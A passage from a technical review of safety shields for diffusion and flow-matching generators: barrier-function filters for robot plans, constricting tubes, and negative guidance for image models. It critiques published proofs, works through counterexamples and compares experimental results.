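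The 2025 theorems replace the jumps with the offset and no longer mention probability. They state that the finished path is safe regardless of the noise if denoising behaves like smooth motion. This assumption is doubtful because the proof defines velocity as the change in one step divided by the step length Δτ, in the limit of short steps, and a noisy sampler has no such velocity. Its noise in each step has size √Δτ, and dividing that by Δτ gives 1/√Δτ, which grows without limit as the steps shrink.

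Xiao and colleagues answer that, in practice, the random numbers come from bounded distributions. This is true on a computer, where a common method for turning a 32-bit random number into a Gaussian one cannot return anything larger than about 6.7. But bounded noise does not make the motion smooth. A walk that moves by +√Δτ or −√Δτ on each coin flip has bounded steps but still approaches Brownian motion as Δτ shrinks.

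The order of operations in the algorithm gives a better defence. The sampler draws the complete step, including the noise, before the filter corrects it. Unbounded noise therefore cannot push the sample out of the safe set, as it can with filters that use only the state.

The remaining error comes from finite steps. For a roof or a joint limit, h is linear, so this error is zero. For elliptical obstacles, as for the disc, the error is in the safe direction if the filter evaluates h and its gradient at the state before the step. A step-by-step proof could therefore cover most of the paper's own tests, though not a constraint that keeps points inside a round region.

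The theorem also requires small steps, but its formula counts each step as a whole unit of time. In the maze, with N = 256 and α = 1, this makes the required offset practically zero, so the chosen value of 0.01 is ample. If the 256 steps together lasted one unit, a point at the centre of an obstacle would need an offset of 0.58. But with unit steps and a rate of 1, the condition requires the filter to close the whole gap in roughly one step, so the steps are not small. In practice, Xiao and colleagues found that filtering only the last step could leave violations and that at least three filtered steps were necessary.

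### The experiments

The maze experiments add two obstacles that the training paths do not avoid. The simple rule covers an elliptical obstacle, and the complex rule covers one closer to a rectangle. The start and goal are random, and the robot earns points for each moment it spends near the goal. In the locomotion tasks, two simulated legged robots, Walker2D and Hopper, have to keep their heads below a roof, and the complex rule requires more clearance when the head is rising faster. In the manipulation task, a robot arm moves objects while keeping its seven joints within their limits, which depend on speed under the complex rule.

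For each rule, the safety measure is the lowest value of h at any point in 100 runs. This is strict, since a single point that breaks the rule makes the measure negative.

| Task and planner | Worst h, simple rule | Worst h, complex rule | Task score | Seconds per denoising step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, unshielded | −0.983 | −0.894 | 1.598 | 0.006 |
| Maze, robust | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.519 | 0.106 |
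| Maze, relaxed | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.557 | 0.107 |
| Maze, time-varying | 0.003 | 0.003 | 1.543 | 0.107 |
| Walker2D, unshielded | −9.375 | −4.891 | 0.346 | 0.037 |
| Walker2D, robust | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.312 | 0.183 |
| Hopper, unshielded | −2.180 | −1.862 | 0.455 | 0.038 |
| Hopper, robust | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.430 | 0.170 |
| Arm, unshielded | −0.057 | −0.065 | 0.650 | 0.038 |
| Arm, robust | 0.072 | 0.069 | 0.925 | 0.088 |

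The shield removed all measured violations. Scores fell slightly in the maze and locomotion tasks, by less than the spread between runs. They rose for the arm, perhaps because an arm that stays within its joint limits collides less with itself. Most of the extra time goes into solving quadratic programs. When at most two constraints matter, an explicit formula replaces the solver and cuts the time per step to 0.007 seconds in the maze and about 0.04 in the other tasks. 100 runs without a violation show only that the violation rate is probably below 3 per cent, so any stronger claim has to rest on the theorem.

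Simpler methods did worse. Moving unsafe points to the boundary worked for the elliptical obstacle but not for the other obstacle, where the worst value was −0.759. Pushing unsafe points along the gradient, without calculating how large a push they need, left violations about as large as with no shield and reduced the maze score to 0.384.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025) obtained very different results in *Safe Flow Matching*, where they tested the three versions on their own navigation task, with 1,000 trials per method. Only 5 to 16 per cent of the paths avoided the obstacles, compared with 11 per cent for the unshielded planner. With a robot arm, the range was 39 to 69 per cent. They blame the randomness of diffusion and the use of an ordinary barrier function, which assumes a safe start. However, the 2025 version of SafeDiffuser includes an offset because the start is unsafe, and when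 Yang and colleagues reran the robust and relaxed versions in the original maze, they again found a worst value of 0.010. Dai and colleagues may have used settings that left a small violation at the end, since even a tiny violation counts as a collision in a safety rate. The contrast at least suggests that the method needs careful tuning to stay safe on a new task.

### How points get stuck

The robust version has a serious side effect, which Xiao and colleagues call a local trap. A point ends up on the boundary of an obstacle, far from the point before it. This happened in every maze run.

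Traps arise because neighbouring points start as independent noise. Suppose one point starts to the left of an obstacle and the next to the right. Without a filter, denoising would bring them together, moving one through the obstacle if necessary. The robust filter stops a point outside the obstacle from entering it. The point can still slide round the edge, but only as fast as the sideways part of its proposed velocity allows. If the sampler pulls it almost straight at the obstacle, the filter cancels nearly all the movement, and denoising may end before the point gets round.

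The finished path then has a gap where the obstacle is. The safety measure is positive because every point is safe, but a robot driving straight across the gap would hit the obstacle. The maze score does not reflect this problem either, since it depends only on reaching the goal.

The relaxed and time-varying versions let points pass through obstacles early on. This reduced the share of runs with at least one trapped point to 46 and 47 per cent respectively, and the share with two or more to 17 and 21 per cent. Filtering only the last ten steps gave shares of 39 per cent with at least one trapped point and 8 per cent with two or more, and took a tenth of the time. Yang and colleagues count any large jump in the path as a trap, whether or not it is at a boundary. By this definition, traps occurred in 100 per cent of runs with the robust version, 72 per cent with the relaxed one and 69 per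 cent with the time-varying one. With six obstacles instead of two, SafeDiffuser produced a trap in every run.

### What the successors prove

SafeFlow, the method of Dai and colleagues, uses flow matching, so all the randomness is in the starting noise. While a point is unsafe, the gain in SafeFlow's barrier condition increases, becoming infinite at the end of generation. With a gain of 1/(1 − t), for example, h follows h(0)(1 − t), which reaches zero at t = 1. The required rate of increase in h stays finite even though the gain does not. If h starts at −3, the required rate is 3 throughout.

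The theorem is the cleanest of these results because it covers every starting noise and needs no offset. It is partly circular, though, because the definition of a valid barrier already requires the final path to be safe. The limit argument shows that this requirement is met in continuous time, but a program with finitely many steps needs a separate check. In the experiments, SafeFlow avoided the obstacles in all 1,000 trials of both tasks.

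SafeFlowMatcher first predicts a rough path by running the flow without a shield, often in a single step. It then corrects this path under a barrier condition, with the learned velocity fading out toward the end. Neighbouring points are already close together when the corrections begin, so they receive similar corrections and the path stays connected. Yang and colleagues measured no traps in 100 maze runs, and a score of 1.632 compared with 1.435 to 1.506 for SafeDiffuser. With 16 correction steps, a whole path took 0.078 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for the relaxed SafeDiffuser. However, the rough path has to be good enough. In a block-stacking task, a single prediction step led to a failed path, and the method needed 600 steps.

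The SafeDiffuser theorem guarantees safety after a finite time. If d is the distance of h below a small target level, the condition makes d shrink at a rate of at least c dᵖ, with p below 1. Unlike with exponential decay, d then reaches zero within a time of d^(1−p)/(c(1 − p)). The correction phase lasts one unit of time, so the guarantee applies only if this bound is below 1. With the published maze settings, c = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the bound is about 20 for a point at the centre of an obstacle, and still about 13 when d is only 0.01. The theorem therefore does not cover the reported runs, and their safety is an experimental finding. When Yang and colleagues halved c, the worst value of h fell to −0.10. With c = 5 and p = 0.5, the bound would be 0.4, and the same tests found no traps or violations at those values.

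*Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) drops strict constraints on each path and instead looks for the distribution closest to the original planner's for which the average of a violation function g is at most zero. In one of its methods, the sampler keeps a penalty weight that rises while the average is above zero, and each denoising step moves the path away from violations in proportion to that weight. This method avoids quadratic programs and adds little to the running time.

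The guarantee is weaker because an average of zero allows half of the paths to violate the rule if the other half satisfy it by the same margin. Zhang and colleagues note that setting g to zero on safe paths prevents this, since the average can then be zero only if violations have probability zero. But they prove only that the procedure converges to a local optimum as the number of denoising steps goes to infinity. Their theorem gives no bound for a finite run, and small violations remained in the maze plans, although they were more than 99 per cent smaller than without a shield.

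Liu, Zhang and You (2026), in *AegisFlow*, criticise the barrier filter for making only the smallest correction the current step needs, so that paths tend to run along the edges of obstacles. Their method instead minimises an objective over the whole generation process. This objective is the sum of the size of the corrections, a penalty that becomes infinite at the boundary of the safe set, and a term for the quality of the result. A correction can therefore begin long before the path gets close to an obstacle.

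Liu and colleagues prove that the exact minimiser stays inside the safe set if it starts there, the set changes slowly enough and the penalty grows fast enough near the boundary. In their analysis, 1/h² grows fast enough. A penalty of 1/h, the kind they use in the maze, is too weak for the proof because the objective can stay finite on a path that touches the boundary. One example is a path where h shrinks like s^0.6, with s the time left until contact. Their maze penalty also allows h to end as low as −0.05.

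The program also only approximates the minimiser, and Liu and colleagues say that the guarantee does not carry over to its output. They suggest adding a barrier filter as a safeguard. In the maze, AegisFlow kept the largest margins, with worst values of 0.049 and 0.071, but took 44 seconds, compared with 5 for SafeDiffuser. In a test with a robot arm, 98 per cent of runs reached the target without a violation.

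### From a safe plan to safe execution

All these guarantees cover only the points of a plan. The robot may still collide between two safe points, as in a trap, or it may be physically unable to follow the plan. For example, a plan may stop just in front of a wall when the robot is already too close to brake in time. The 2023 preprint lists this gap between planning and control as a limitation. The 2025 paper leaves safety between the points to a second controller, which applies its own barrier functions as the robot moves.

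The robot usually carries out only the first move of a plan, then generates a new plan from fresh noise. Even if the current plan is safe, there may be no feasible safe plan after the next move, so some planners keep a backup policy ready.

Zhang and colleagues measured the gap by comparing violations in the plans with violations by the robots. They limited the speed of one joint in Hopper and in Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot. A neural network translated each pair of successive planned states into an action. The plans of all the shielded methods also had to satisfy a barrier condition along planning time, which required h at each state to be at least a fixed fraction of its value at the previous state.

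| Method | Hopper, planned | Hopper, executed | Swimmer, planned | Swimmer, executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unshielded planner | 2.55 | 2.61 | 8.38 | 1.12 |
| SafeDiffuser | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Constrained Diffusers, price method | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

SafeDiffuser's plans contained no violations in either task, but the robots still broke the rule when they carried them out. In Swimmer, the price method's slightly imperfect plans led to far safer behaviour. Zhang and colleagues think those plans stayed closer to the movements in the translating network's training data, so the network chose better actions. Removing the condition along planning time left SafeDiffuser's planned violations in Hopper at zero but raised the executed ones from 0.28 to 1.13.

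Moving obstacles are harder to avoid, because a plan can be safe only with respect to the obstacle's current position. In a task where a ball had to avoid another moving ball whose future path was unknown, SafeDiffuser reduced the violation rate only from 38 to 22 per cent. The price method, which also used only the obstacle's current state, reduced it to 2 per cent.

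## Constricting barriers: a filter that sees the noise before it acts

SafeDiffuser corrects each step after the computer has drawn the noise, but its theorems treat denoising as smooth motion and don't use this order. In a 2026 paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Gadginmath and colleagues based their guarantee on drawing the noise before making the correction. Their safety theorem is correct and covers every noise sequence. However, their program solves an easier problem than the theorem requires, and a second theorem, about how far the filter shifts the model's outputs, is false.

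### A tube that shrinks to the safe set

The starting noise usually lies outside the safe set, so the method begins with a larger set. It replaces h with

h̃(x, t) = h(x) + ε(t)

The allowance ε starts at or above max(0, −h(x_K)), which makes the starting noise x_K acceptable. It never grows during sampling and reaches zero at the end. The states with h̃ ≥ 0 therefore form a tube that narrows to the safe set as t runs from T down to 0. The simplest schedule is linear, ε(t) = ε₀ t/T. Each run has its own tube because ε₀ depends on the starting noise.

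SafeDiffuser's time-varying version already uses a tube of this shape. It requires h ≥ σ, with σ rising to zero, and setting ε = −σ gives the same tube.

*Constricting Tubes for Prescribed-Time Safe Control* (Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) develops the idea for machines that have no random noise and whose motors have limited force. If h starts at −3 and the machine can raise it by only 0.5 per unit of time at the worst point in the tube, a linear tube must take at least six units to close. A sampler has no force limit, so this minimum does not apply to it.

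### The proof by induction

At each step, the program computes the proposal y_k = x_k + v Δt + g√Δt ξ_k, with the noise ξ_k already drawn. The filter then adds the smallest correction u_k Δt for which the new state x_{k−1} satisfies

h̃(x_{k−1}, t_{k−1}) ≥ (1 − αΔt) h̃(x_k, t_k)

The choice of ε makes h̃ non-negative at the start. If αΔt is at most 1, the condition then keeps h̃ non-negative at every later step by induction, as with an ordinary barrier. At step 0, the final step, the allowance is zero, so h(x₀) ≥ 0 and the output is in the safe set.

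This proof doesn't use probability. The noise enters only through y_k, whose value is known when the filter acts, so the filter can cancel even an extreme draw, which a filter that uses only the state cannot do. The proof makes no assumptions about the shape of the safe set or about the network, which may be badly trained, but it does assume that a suitable correction exists at every step.

For example, suppose a single number starts at −2 and must end at 0 or above. Sampling takes four steps of length 0.25, with a gain of 1 and a linear allowance.

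| Time left | Allowance ε | Proposed x | Lowest permitted x | x after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | (start) | | −2 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | −2.4 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.6 | −1 | −0.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.9 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.225 | 0.225 |

### A condition that is too strict for noise

In the last row, the filter moves an output that was already safe. The factor 1 − αΔt causes this by limiting how fast h̃ may fall. That limit suits smooth motion, but over a short step noise changes h far more than the drift does. The filter therefore cancels almost every draw that lowers h and keeps every draw that raises it, so h tends to rise over successive steps.

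The filter's corrections can together move the output far outside the model's usual range, even though each is the smallest that the condition allows. Take a random walk that starts at 0, has no drift and runs for one unit of time with g = 1. Without a filter, its final position follows a standard Gaussian distribution. With a filter that requires it to stay at 0 or above and has a gain of 1, the average final position is about 3.2 for 100 steps, 10 for 1,000 and 32 for 10,000.

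The same strictness can leave the filter with no solution. Suppose a pixel has to match a target colour, h is 0.005 minus the squared distance from that colour, and the allowance falls from 3 to 0 over 200 steps. If the pixel matches the target when the allowance is 0.3, h̃ is 0.305. After the next step h̃ can be at most 0.290, but with a gain of 0.5 the condition requires at least 0.304.

Requiring only h̃ ≥ 0 after each step fixes both problems. The induction still works, and every point of the safe set now satisfies the requirement. In the random walk, the average final position drops to about 0.8, regardless of the number of steps.

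### The program solves a linear approximation

When h is curved, the exact condition can be hard to solve for u. Gadginmath and colleagues therefore replace h̃ with its tangent at the current state. This gives a linear constraint, so the smallest correction has the same closed form as in an ordinary barrier filter.

As in SafeDiffuser, the linear test's error for a curved h grows with the square of the distance moved. *Capability Composition in Heterogeneous Teams via Barrier-Guided Diffusion Sampling* (Morales, Egerstedt and colleagues, 2026) points out that for a noisy step this square is of order g²Δt, as is the fall in h̃ that the condition permits. A step can therefore pass the linear test but fail the exact one.

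Suppose a point that must stay inside the unit disc sits on the edge at (1, 0), and the noise pushes it sideways by 0.1. The tangent approximation gives no change in h, but h falls to −0.01. Larger sideways draws lower h further, and because Gaussian noise is unbounded, no fixed safety margin covers all of them. The theorem's sure guarantee therefore does not carry over to the program. Gadginmath and colleagues say they have no bound on the resulting violation. They suggest a small margin as practical protection and leave a rigorous analysis to future work.

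Morales and colleagues, who include Pasqualetti, tried to close this gap. After computing a correction, their program tests the exact condition. If the test fails, the program draws a new tangent at the point it has reached and tries again, up to 300 times. It evaluates h on an estimate of the finished trajectory, because the noisy draft contains little information about that trajectory. It stops applying corrections once h reaches 0.15, which limits the ratchet.

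They tested this on teams of simulated robots. In the river task, a land vehicle must ride a vessel to the other bank. In the escape room, one agent must stand on a pad to open a door for the other. The models had learned only from robots moving alone, so cooperation had to come from the constraints. A third setting adapted the river task to a testbed of real robots, with rules against collisions. The table gives the percentage of generated trajectories that satisfied all the constraints.

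| Method | River | Escape room | Robot testbed setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier filter with repeated correction | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Projection onto the safe set at every step | 100 | 36 | 99 |
| Projection of the finished sample | 44 | 2 | 54 |
| Penalty for violations | 16 | 0 | 14 |
| Rejection sampling | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the repeated corrections, no escape-room trajectory satisfied the constraints. Morales and colleagues think that most of the remaining failures occur at local maxima of h, where the gradient vanishes and so gives the search no direction. Projection did slightly better in that task, but the squared size of its corrections was about 400 times as large, and its trajectories ended further from those of the unshielded model. Rejection failed everywhere because the unshielded models almost never produce cooperative trajectories by chance.

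The program returns the final value of h with each trajectory, so an operator can discard the failures and keep only trajectories that satisfy the constraints, whatever went wrong during sampling. In the escape room, getting one such trajectory takes 3.3 tries on average.

### The false theorem about distance from the model

Gadginmath and colleagues also claim to know how far the filter shifts the distribution of outputs. Their formula for the KL divergence between the shielded and unshielded distributions is

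½ E ∫ |u|² / g² dt

The formula comes from a standard fact about Gaussians. If a correction shifts a Gaussian of variance g²Δt by uΔt, the divergence between the shifted and original Gaussians is the squared shift divided by twice the variance, or |u|²Δt/(2g²). Adding this up over the steps gives the divergence between whole trajectories, and the divergence between final outputs cannot be larger. A correction of a given size would then add the least divergence when the noise is strong, which is one of the main arguments for a tube that forces most of the correction early.

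The argument holds only if u is fixed before the noise is drawn. Here the filter sets u afterwards and cancels some draws but not others, so the result is not a shifted Gaussian.

The following one-step counterexample is not in the paper. Let the starting state x₁ and the noise ξ be independent standard Gaussian numbers, with no drift, h(x) = x, and the step length, gain and noise strength all equal to 1. The output is x₁ + ξ without the filter and max(0, x₁ + ξ) with it. Half of the filtered outputs are exactly 0, which has probability zero without the filter, so the divergence is infinite.

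The formula gives 0.5. The correction is zero in half of the cases and |x₁ + ξ| in the others. Since x₁ + ξ has variance 2, the mean square of the correction is 1, and the formula halves it. The result is below even ln 2 (about 0.69), the smallest possible divergence for any distribution confined to a safe set of probability one half. Linearisation does not cause the discrepancy, because h is linear and the program makes exactly the same correction.

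A later version of the paper keeps the theorem, with a proof that conditions on the noise, but this does not repair the theorem. Once the state and the noise are both fixed, each sampler has only one possible next state, and the divergence is infinite whenever the two next states differ.

The error does not affect safety. At each step, the filter still makes the smallest movement its condition allows, but there is no proof that this keeps the outputs close to the model's own. A different filter could replace an unsafe draw with a new one from the part of the Gaussian that leads to a safe step. In the example, this keeps every output safe and reduces the divergence to at most 1.

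### What the experiments found

Gadginmath and colleagues report no violations in any of their experiments. In the first, a diffusion model generated ten-second trajectories, each with about 1,000 points, of the Lorenz system, three equations whose chaotic solutions trace a butterfly-shaped curve. The constraint compares the movement between neighbouring points with the velocity that the equations prescribe, and allows an average squared mismatch of 0.001. The unshielded model produced convincing butterfly shapes that did not follow the equations from the given starting point, while the shielded trajectory stayed close to the true solution. Most of the correction came in the first fifth of sampling, and little came after the first two fifths.

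The printed constraint cannot be quite what the program used, because it would give a mismatch of about 60,000 for pure noise, while the reported starting violation is about 16. It would also reject the exact solution, because a straight line between two points 0.01 seconds apart misses the curve's bend. At (10, 15, 25), a typical point on the butterfly, this alone produces a squared mismatch of about 27. The set covered by the theorem would then consist of crude numerical approximations to the equations and exclude their true solutions.

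The image experiments used an existing model that generates pictures of bedrooms, 256 by 256 pixels in size. The filter had to place a given 50-by-70-pixel picture of a window at a fixed position. Each of the window's 3,500 pixels had its own barrier function, with a tolerance of 0.005 in squared colour distance, or about five levels per colour channel on a scale from 0 to 255. The tolerance was looser near the edges so that the window could blend into the wall. The window appeared correctly with both 50 and 200 sampling steps, but the rest of the room looked worse with 50.

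They then compared four schedules for the allowance, using 200 steps and 500 images for each. The exponential and cubic schedules close the tube faster at first than the linear one. Quality scores cover only the area outside the window. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of two sets of images and is zero if those statistics match. The Vendi score measures diversity and is 7.35 for the unshielded model.

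| Schedule | Allowance left halfway | Largest linearisation error | FID | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 50% | 7.42 | 47.09 | 6.62 |
| Exponential, λ = 1.5 | 32% | 10.04 | 47.22 | 6.64 |
| Exponential, λ = 3 | 18% | 5.81 | 47.22 | 6.66 |
| Cubic | 12.5% | 22.69 | 47.20 | 6.65 |

The schedule barely affected quality. Diversity fell by about a tenth, which Gadginmath and colleagues attribute to the identical window in every picture. The FID of 47 is hard to interpret because two batches of 500 images from the same unshielded model would also have a nonzero FID, which the paper does not report. The filter took about 33 milliseconds per step, which added roughly 13 per cent to the running time.

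The linearisation errors come from a single starting noise, but they are more than a thousand times the tolerance of 0.005. The cubic schedule closes 87.5 per cent of the tube in the first half of sampling, more than any of the others, so Gadginmath and colleagues cannot be right that its large error comes from closing the tube late.

The linear condition also doesn't ensure recovery from errors of this size. If h̃ fell to −5.8 early in the run, the condition with a gain of 0.5 would require it to climb back only to about −3.5 by the end. The clean record is therefore an experimental result. The ratchet may have helped by pushing pixels toward their target colours.

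This task did not need the approximation. The permitted colours for each pixel form a ball around the target, so the exact smallest correction moves the proposed colour straight toward the target until it is inside the ball. With the weaker requirement h̃ ≥ 0, this correction takes as little computation as the linear formula, and the theorem would cover the program.

Another test switched the filter off before sampling ended. The window looked the same when the filter was off for the last 5 per cent of sampling time. The thin bars across the glass disappeared when it was off for the last 30 per cent, and the window itself disappeared when it was off for the last 90 per cent. Early corrections thus settle the rough layout, but fine detail depends on later ones.

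In a further test, the filter could use either of two windows, and the starting noise determined which one appeared. The method can therefore handle a safe set made of two separate pieces. The barrier function for such a set is the maximum of two functions, and the program replaces this maximum with a smooth approximation. The approximation is always slightly higher than the true maximum, so it can accept a picture that narrowly fails both conditions. Morales and colleagues subtract a constant from their approximation to prevent this.

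The filter also darkened the lower third of the picture while keeping recognisable furniture, whereas projection at every step produced a flat black band. A version with a brown target was so lenient that passing it means little, because a colour value could be off by a quarter of its full range even in the bottom row.

The last experiment used Push-T, where a robot arm pushes a T-shaped block into position. An existing diffusion model planned short sequences of waypoints, and the constraint required smooth motion. The filtered plans met this constraint every time, though a smooth path can still lead into an obstacle.

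### Constraints on a compressed image

Stable Diffusion, an image generator, runs its sampler on a compressed code of 16,384 numbers. A decoder D then turns the finished code z into a 512 by 512 pixel image. Gadginmath and colleagues applied the window constraint to this model by using h(D(z)) as the barrier function and computing its gradient through the decoder. Something like a window appeared in the right place, but it was blurred, had the wrong colours and merged into the wall.

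They attribute the failures to the decoder, which can turn different codes into similar pictures and reconstructs images imperfectly. That cannot be the whole explanation because, as they also note, the decoded picture D(z) satisfies the constraint if h(D(z)) is non-negative at the end. A failed constraint therefore means that the final value was negative. Linearisation is a likely cause, since the decoder makes the barrier function strongly curved.

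The constraint may also be impossible for any code to satisfy. A patch of 50 by 70 pixels corresponds to about 220 numbers in the code but contains 10,500 colour values. If the decoder cannot produce that exact patch, the safe set is empty and no filter can enforce the constraint.

### Learned scores as barrier functions

All these constraints can be written as formulas. For harmful content, Gadginmath and colleagues tried using neural classifiers and scores from CLIP, a network that rates how well an image matches a description. These sometimes rated unsafe samples as safe. The barrier function was then positive and the condition already held, so the filter made no correction. These failures belong to the specification gap because the theorem still held.

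## Negative guidance in image generators: steering away from unsafe examples

Several shields for image generators use negative guidance, which pushes the sampler away from collected examples of harmful images, called negatives, without retraining the model. The operator does not need a formula for harmful images. An exact formula for the push exists, but computing it would require knowing every image the model can produce and whether each is safe, so practical methods approximate it.

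A noisy draft has the form xₜ = a x₀ + σε, where x₀ is a finished image, ε is standard Gaussian noise, and a and σ depend on the time t. Many finished images could produce the same draft. The denoiser D(xₜ) is their average, weighted by how probable each one is given the draft. A diffusion network estimates D, and the score is then (a D(xₜ) − xₜ)/σ².

### Doob's h-transform

Let π(x, t) be the probability that the unshielded sampler, now at x, will end in the safe set. Doob's h-transform, a classical result in probability theory, adds the drift

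u = g² ∇ log π(x, t)

Mathematicians usually write h for this probability, but here h is the barrier function. Wang, Teter and colleagues derived a push of the same form for paths that never leave the safe set, whereas in this case only the final image has to be safe.

For example, suppose a random walk with no drift and g = 1 has to end at 0 or above. With one unit of time left, the transform pushes a walk at −1 upward at a rate of 1.5 and a walk at +1 at a rate of 0.29. With 0.01 units left, the rate is about 101 for the walk at −1 and practically zero for the walk at +1. The push is therefore weak where a safe ending is already likely, and it grows without limit as time runs out for a walk still below 0.

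*Conditional Diffusion Guidance under Hard Constraint* (Guo, Tang and Xu, 2026) proves that the corrected process ends in the exact conditional distribution, so its output is safe with probability one. A single run replaces the 1/P tries that rejection sampling needs on average. The result requires continuous time, an exact score and an exact π. If a program uses estimates instead, the paper still bounds the distance between the actual and ideal distributions, and that distance limits the share of unsafe outputs. But the bound depends on the size of the estimation errors, which an operator rarely knows.

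### Shielded Diffusion: a push within a fixed radius

Kirchhof, Thornton and colleagues (2024), in *Shielded Diffusion*, call the transform generally intractable and use a geometric rule instead. They want to stop generators from copying training images and to make repeated pictures from one prompt more varied. They place a ball of radius r around each protected image zₖ. If the predicted image D lies inside a ball, the method moves it straight out to the surface:

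Δₖ = (r/|D − zₖ| − 1)(D − zₖ) if |D − zₖ| < r, and 0 otherwise

The sampler adds up these pushes and takes its next step toward the corrected prediction. Usually at most one protected image is close enough to have an effect, and most pushes occur early in the run. The method therefore needs little enough computation to protect all 1.2 million training images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

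If the balls do not overlap, the corrected prediction is never inside any of them. When balls overlap, the pushes can partly cancel. Suppose the protected images are the numbers 0 and 1, with a radius of 0.8, and the prediction is 0.4. The ball around 0 pushes the prediction up by 0.4, and the ball around 1 pushes it down by 0.2. The corrected prediction is 0.6, which is still inside both balls.

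The guarantee also applies to the model's prediction, which is an average of the possible outputs, rather than to the output itself. Suppose a draft could end at 0 or 2 with equal odds, and the protected image is at 0, surrounded by a ball of radius 0.5. The prediction is 1, which is outside the ball, so the method does nothing, even though half of the possible outputs are copies of the protected image. If the prediction later settles near 0, the method can begin to push it away. The output itself is outside the interior of every ball if the method stays active through the last step and that step returns the corrected prediction without adding noise. Distance is also an imperfect measure of copying, since a mirror image of a protected photograph can lie far outside its ball.

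### The Safe Denoiser identity

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models*, start from an exact relation. Let D_safe be the average of the safe images that could lie behind a draft, D_unsafe the average of the unsafe ones, and w the probability that the image behind the draft is unsafe. The overall average is a mixture of the two:

D = (1 − w) D_safe + w D_unsafe

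Subtracting the last term and dividing by 1 − w gives D_safe = (D − w D_unsafe)/(1 − w). Since 1/(1 − w) equals 1 + w/(1 − w), this becomes

D_safe = D + β* (D − D_unsafe), with β* = w/(1 − w)

The safe prediction is thus the ordinary prediction pushed away from the unsafe one. The weight β* is the odds that the draft leads to an unsafe image. By Bayes' rule, these odds equal Z_unsafe p_unsafe(xₜ) / (Z_safe p_safe(xₜ)), where Z_unsafe and Z_safe are the shares of unsafe and safe images, and p_unsafe and p_safe are the densities of the drafts they produce. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues, 2024) had already derived the same odds as the correct weight for avoiding an unwanted class.

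Replacing D with D_safe is Doob's transform in another form. The density of drafts that lead to safe images is proportional to the density of all drafts times π. The gradient of log π is therefore the difference between the safe score and the ordinary score, which is

∇ log π = (a/σ²)(D_safe − D)

*Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions* (Jaiswal and Farooque, 2026) gives this formula for any yes-or-no constraint. Safe Denoiser would therefore sample from the exact conditional distribution if it ran in continuous time with a perfect network and exact values of β* and D_unsafe.

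For example, suppose a model can produce only two images, the numbers −1 (unsafe) and 1 (safe), with equal odds. If a = 1, σ = 1 and the draft is −0.5, the unsafe image is about 2.72 times as likely as the safe one, and D is about −0.46. The identity gives −0.46 + 2.72 × (−0.46 + 1), which up to rounding is 1, the safe image.

### What a finite set of examples loses

The program has only a few hundred or a few thousand negatives x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ᴺ⁾. It estimates the unsafe denoiser as their weighted average,

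D̂_unsafe = Σ x⁽ⁿ⁾ q(xₜ | x⁽ⁿ⁾) / Σ q(xₜ | x⁽ⁿ⁾)

where q is the Gaussian density of the draft if image n lies behind it. In high dimensions this average often collapses to one picture. At σ = 1, a negative whose squared distance from the draft is smaller by 20 gets about 22,000 times the weight. An unsafe image unlike any of the negatives contributes nothing to the estimate.

Kim and colleagues approximate the weight β* more crudely, because its denominator involves all safe images, which for a model like Stable Diffusion means billions of training pictures. They keep only the numerator, which they estimate by averaging q over the negatives, and multiply it by a hand-tuned constant η. Unlike the true odds, this product is bounded at a given noise level.

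In the two-image example, η = 7.7 makes the approximate weight correct for the draft at −0.5. If σ then falls to 0.3 while the draft stays at −0.5, the true odds rise to about 67,000, but the approximate weight is only 2.6. The corrected prediction is −0.9999 when it should be 1. As the model settles on an unsafe image, D moves so close to D_unsafe that only an enormous weight could still steer the draft away from that image.

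Estimating the odds directly makes the push sensitive to small errors in w when w is close to 1. If w rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the weight rises from 99 to 999. *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) criticises dynamic negative guidance for this sensitivity.

Jaiswal and Farooque tested how much the size of the push matters by giving every sample at a given noise level a push of equal size, while keeping the direction, schedule and average size unchanged. The share of small test images that met the constraint fell by 17 to 18.5 percentage points. Their own method, which trains a network to estimate π, also falls short of the theorem. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it raised the share of images that met a constraint from 7.2 to 60 per cent, whereas an exact transform would reach 100.

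Kim and colleagues tested Safe Denoiser on a face generator with female faces as the negatives. An exact method would have produced no female faces. Safe Denoiser reduced their share from 64 to 55.6 per cent, according to a classifier. Shielded Diffusion reduced it to 53.1 per cent but damaged the images, raising the FID from 109 to 131, while Safe Denoiser lowered the FID to 97. Both methods did much better at removing chihuahuas from an ImageNet model, where the share of images that a classifier recognised as chihuahuas fell from 68 per cent to zero. A few examples probably cover one dog breed far better than they cover half of all human faces.

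### Safety-Guided Flow: one kernel for both methods

Kim, Kim and Park (2026), in *Safety-Guided Flow*, derive the push from a potential E, which measures how different a sample x is from the negatives y₁, …, y_N. They use the squared maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of samples. With the Gaussian kernel k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|²/(2σ²)), where σ is now a chosen width, it is a constant minus (2/N) Σ k(x, yᵢ). The sampler climbs this potential, so its velocity gains the term

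λ(t) ∇E(x) = λ(t) · (2/(Nσ²)) Σ k(x, yᵢ)(x − yᵢ)

Each negative pushes the sample directly away from itself. The push from a single negative is strongest at a distance of σ, where it is about six times as strong as at 0.1σ and 18 times as strong as at 3σ. It falls to zero at the negative, so a sample that almost exactly copies a negative is barely pushed. In Shielded Diffusion, by contrast, the push is strongest near the centre of the ball.

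The sum points from a kernel-weighted average of the negatives toward the sample. The image version of Safe Denoiser replaces q with a fixed-width kernel and applies it to the predicted image, so it pushes in the same direction, and the two methods differ only in how strongly they push.

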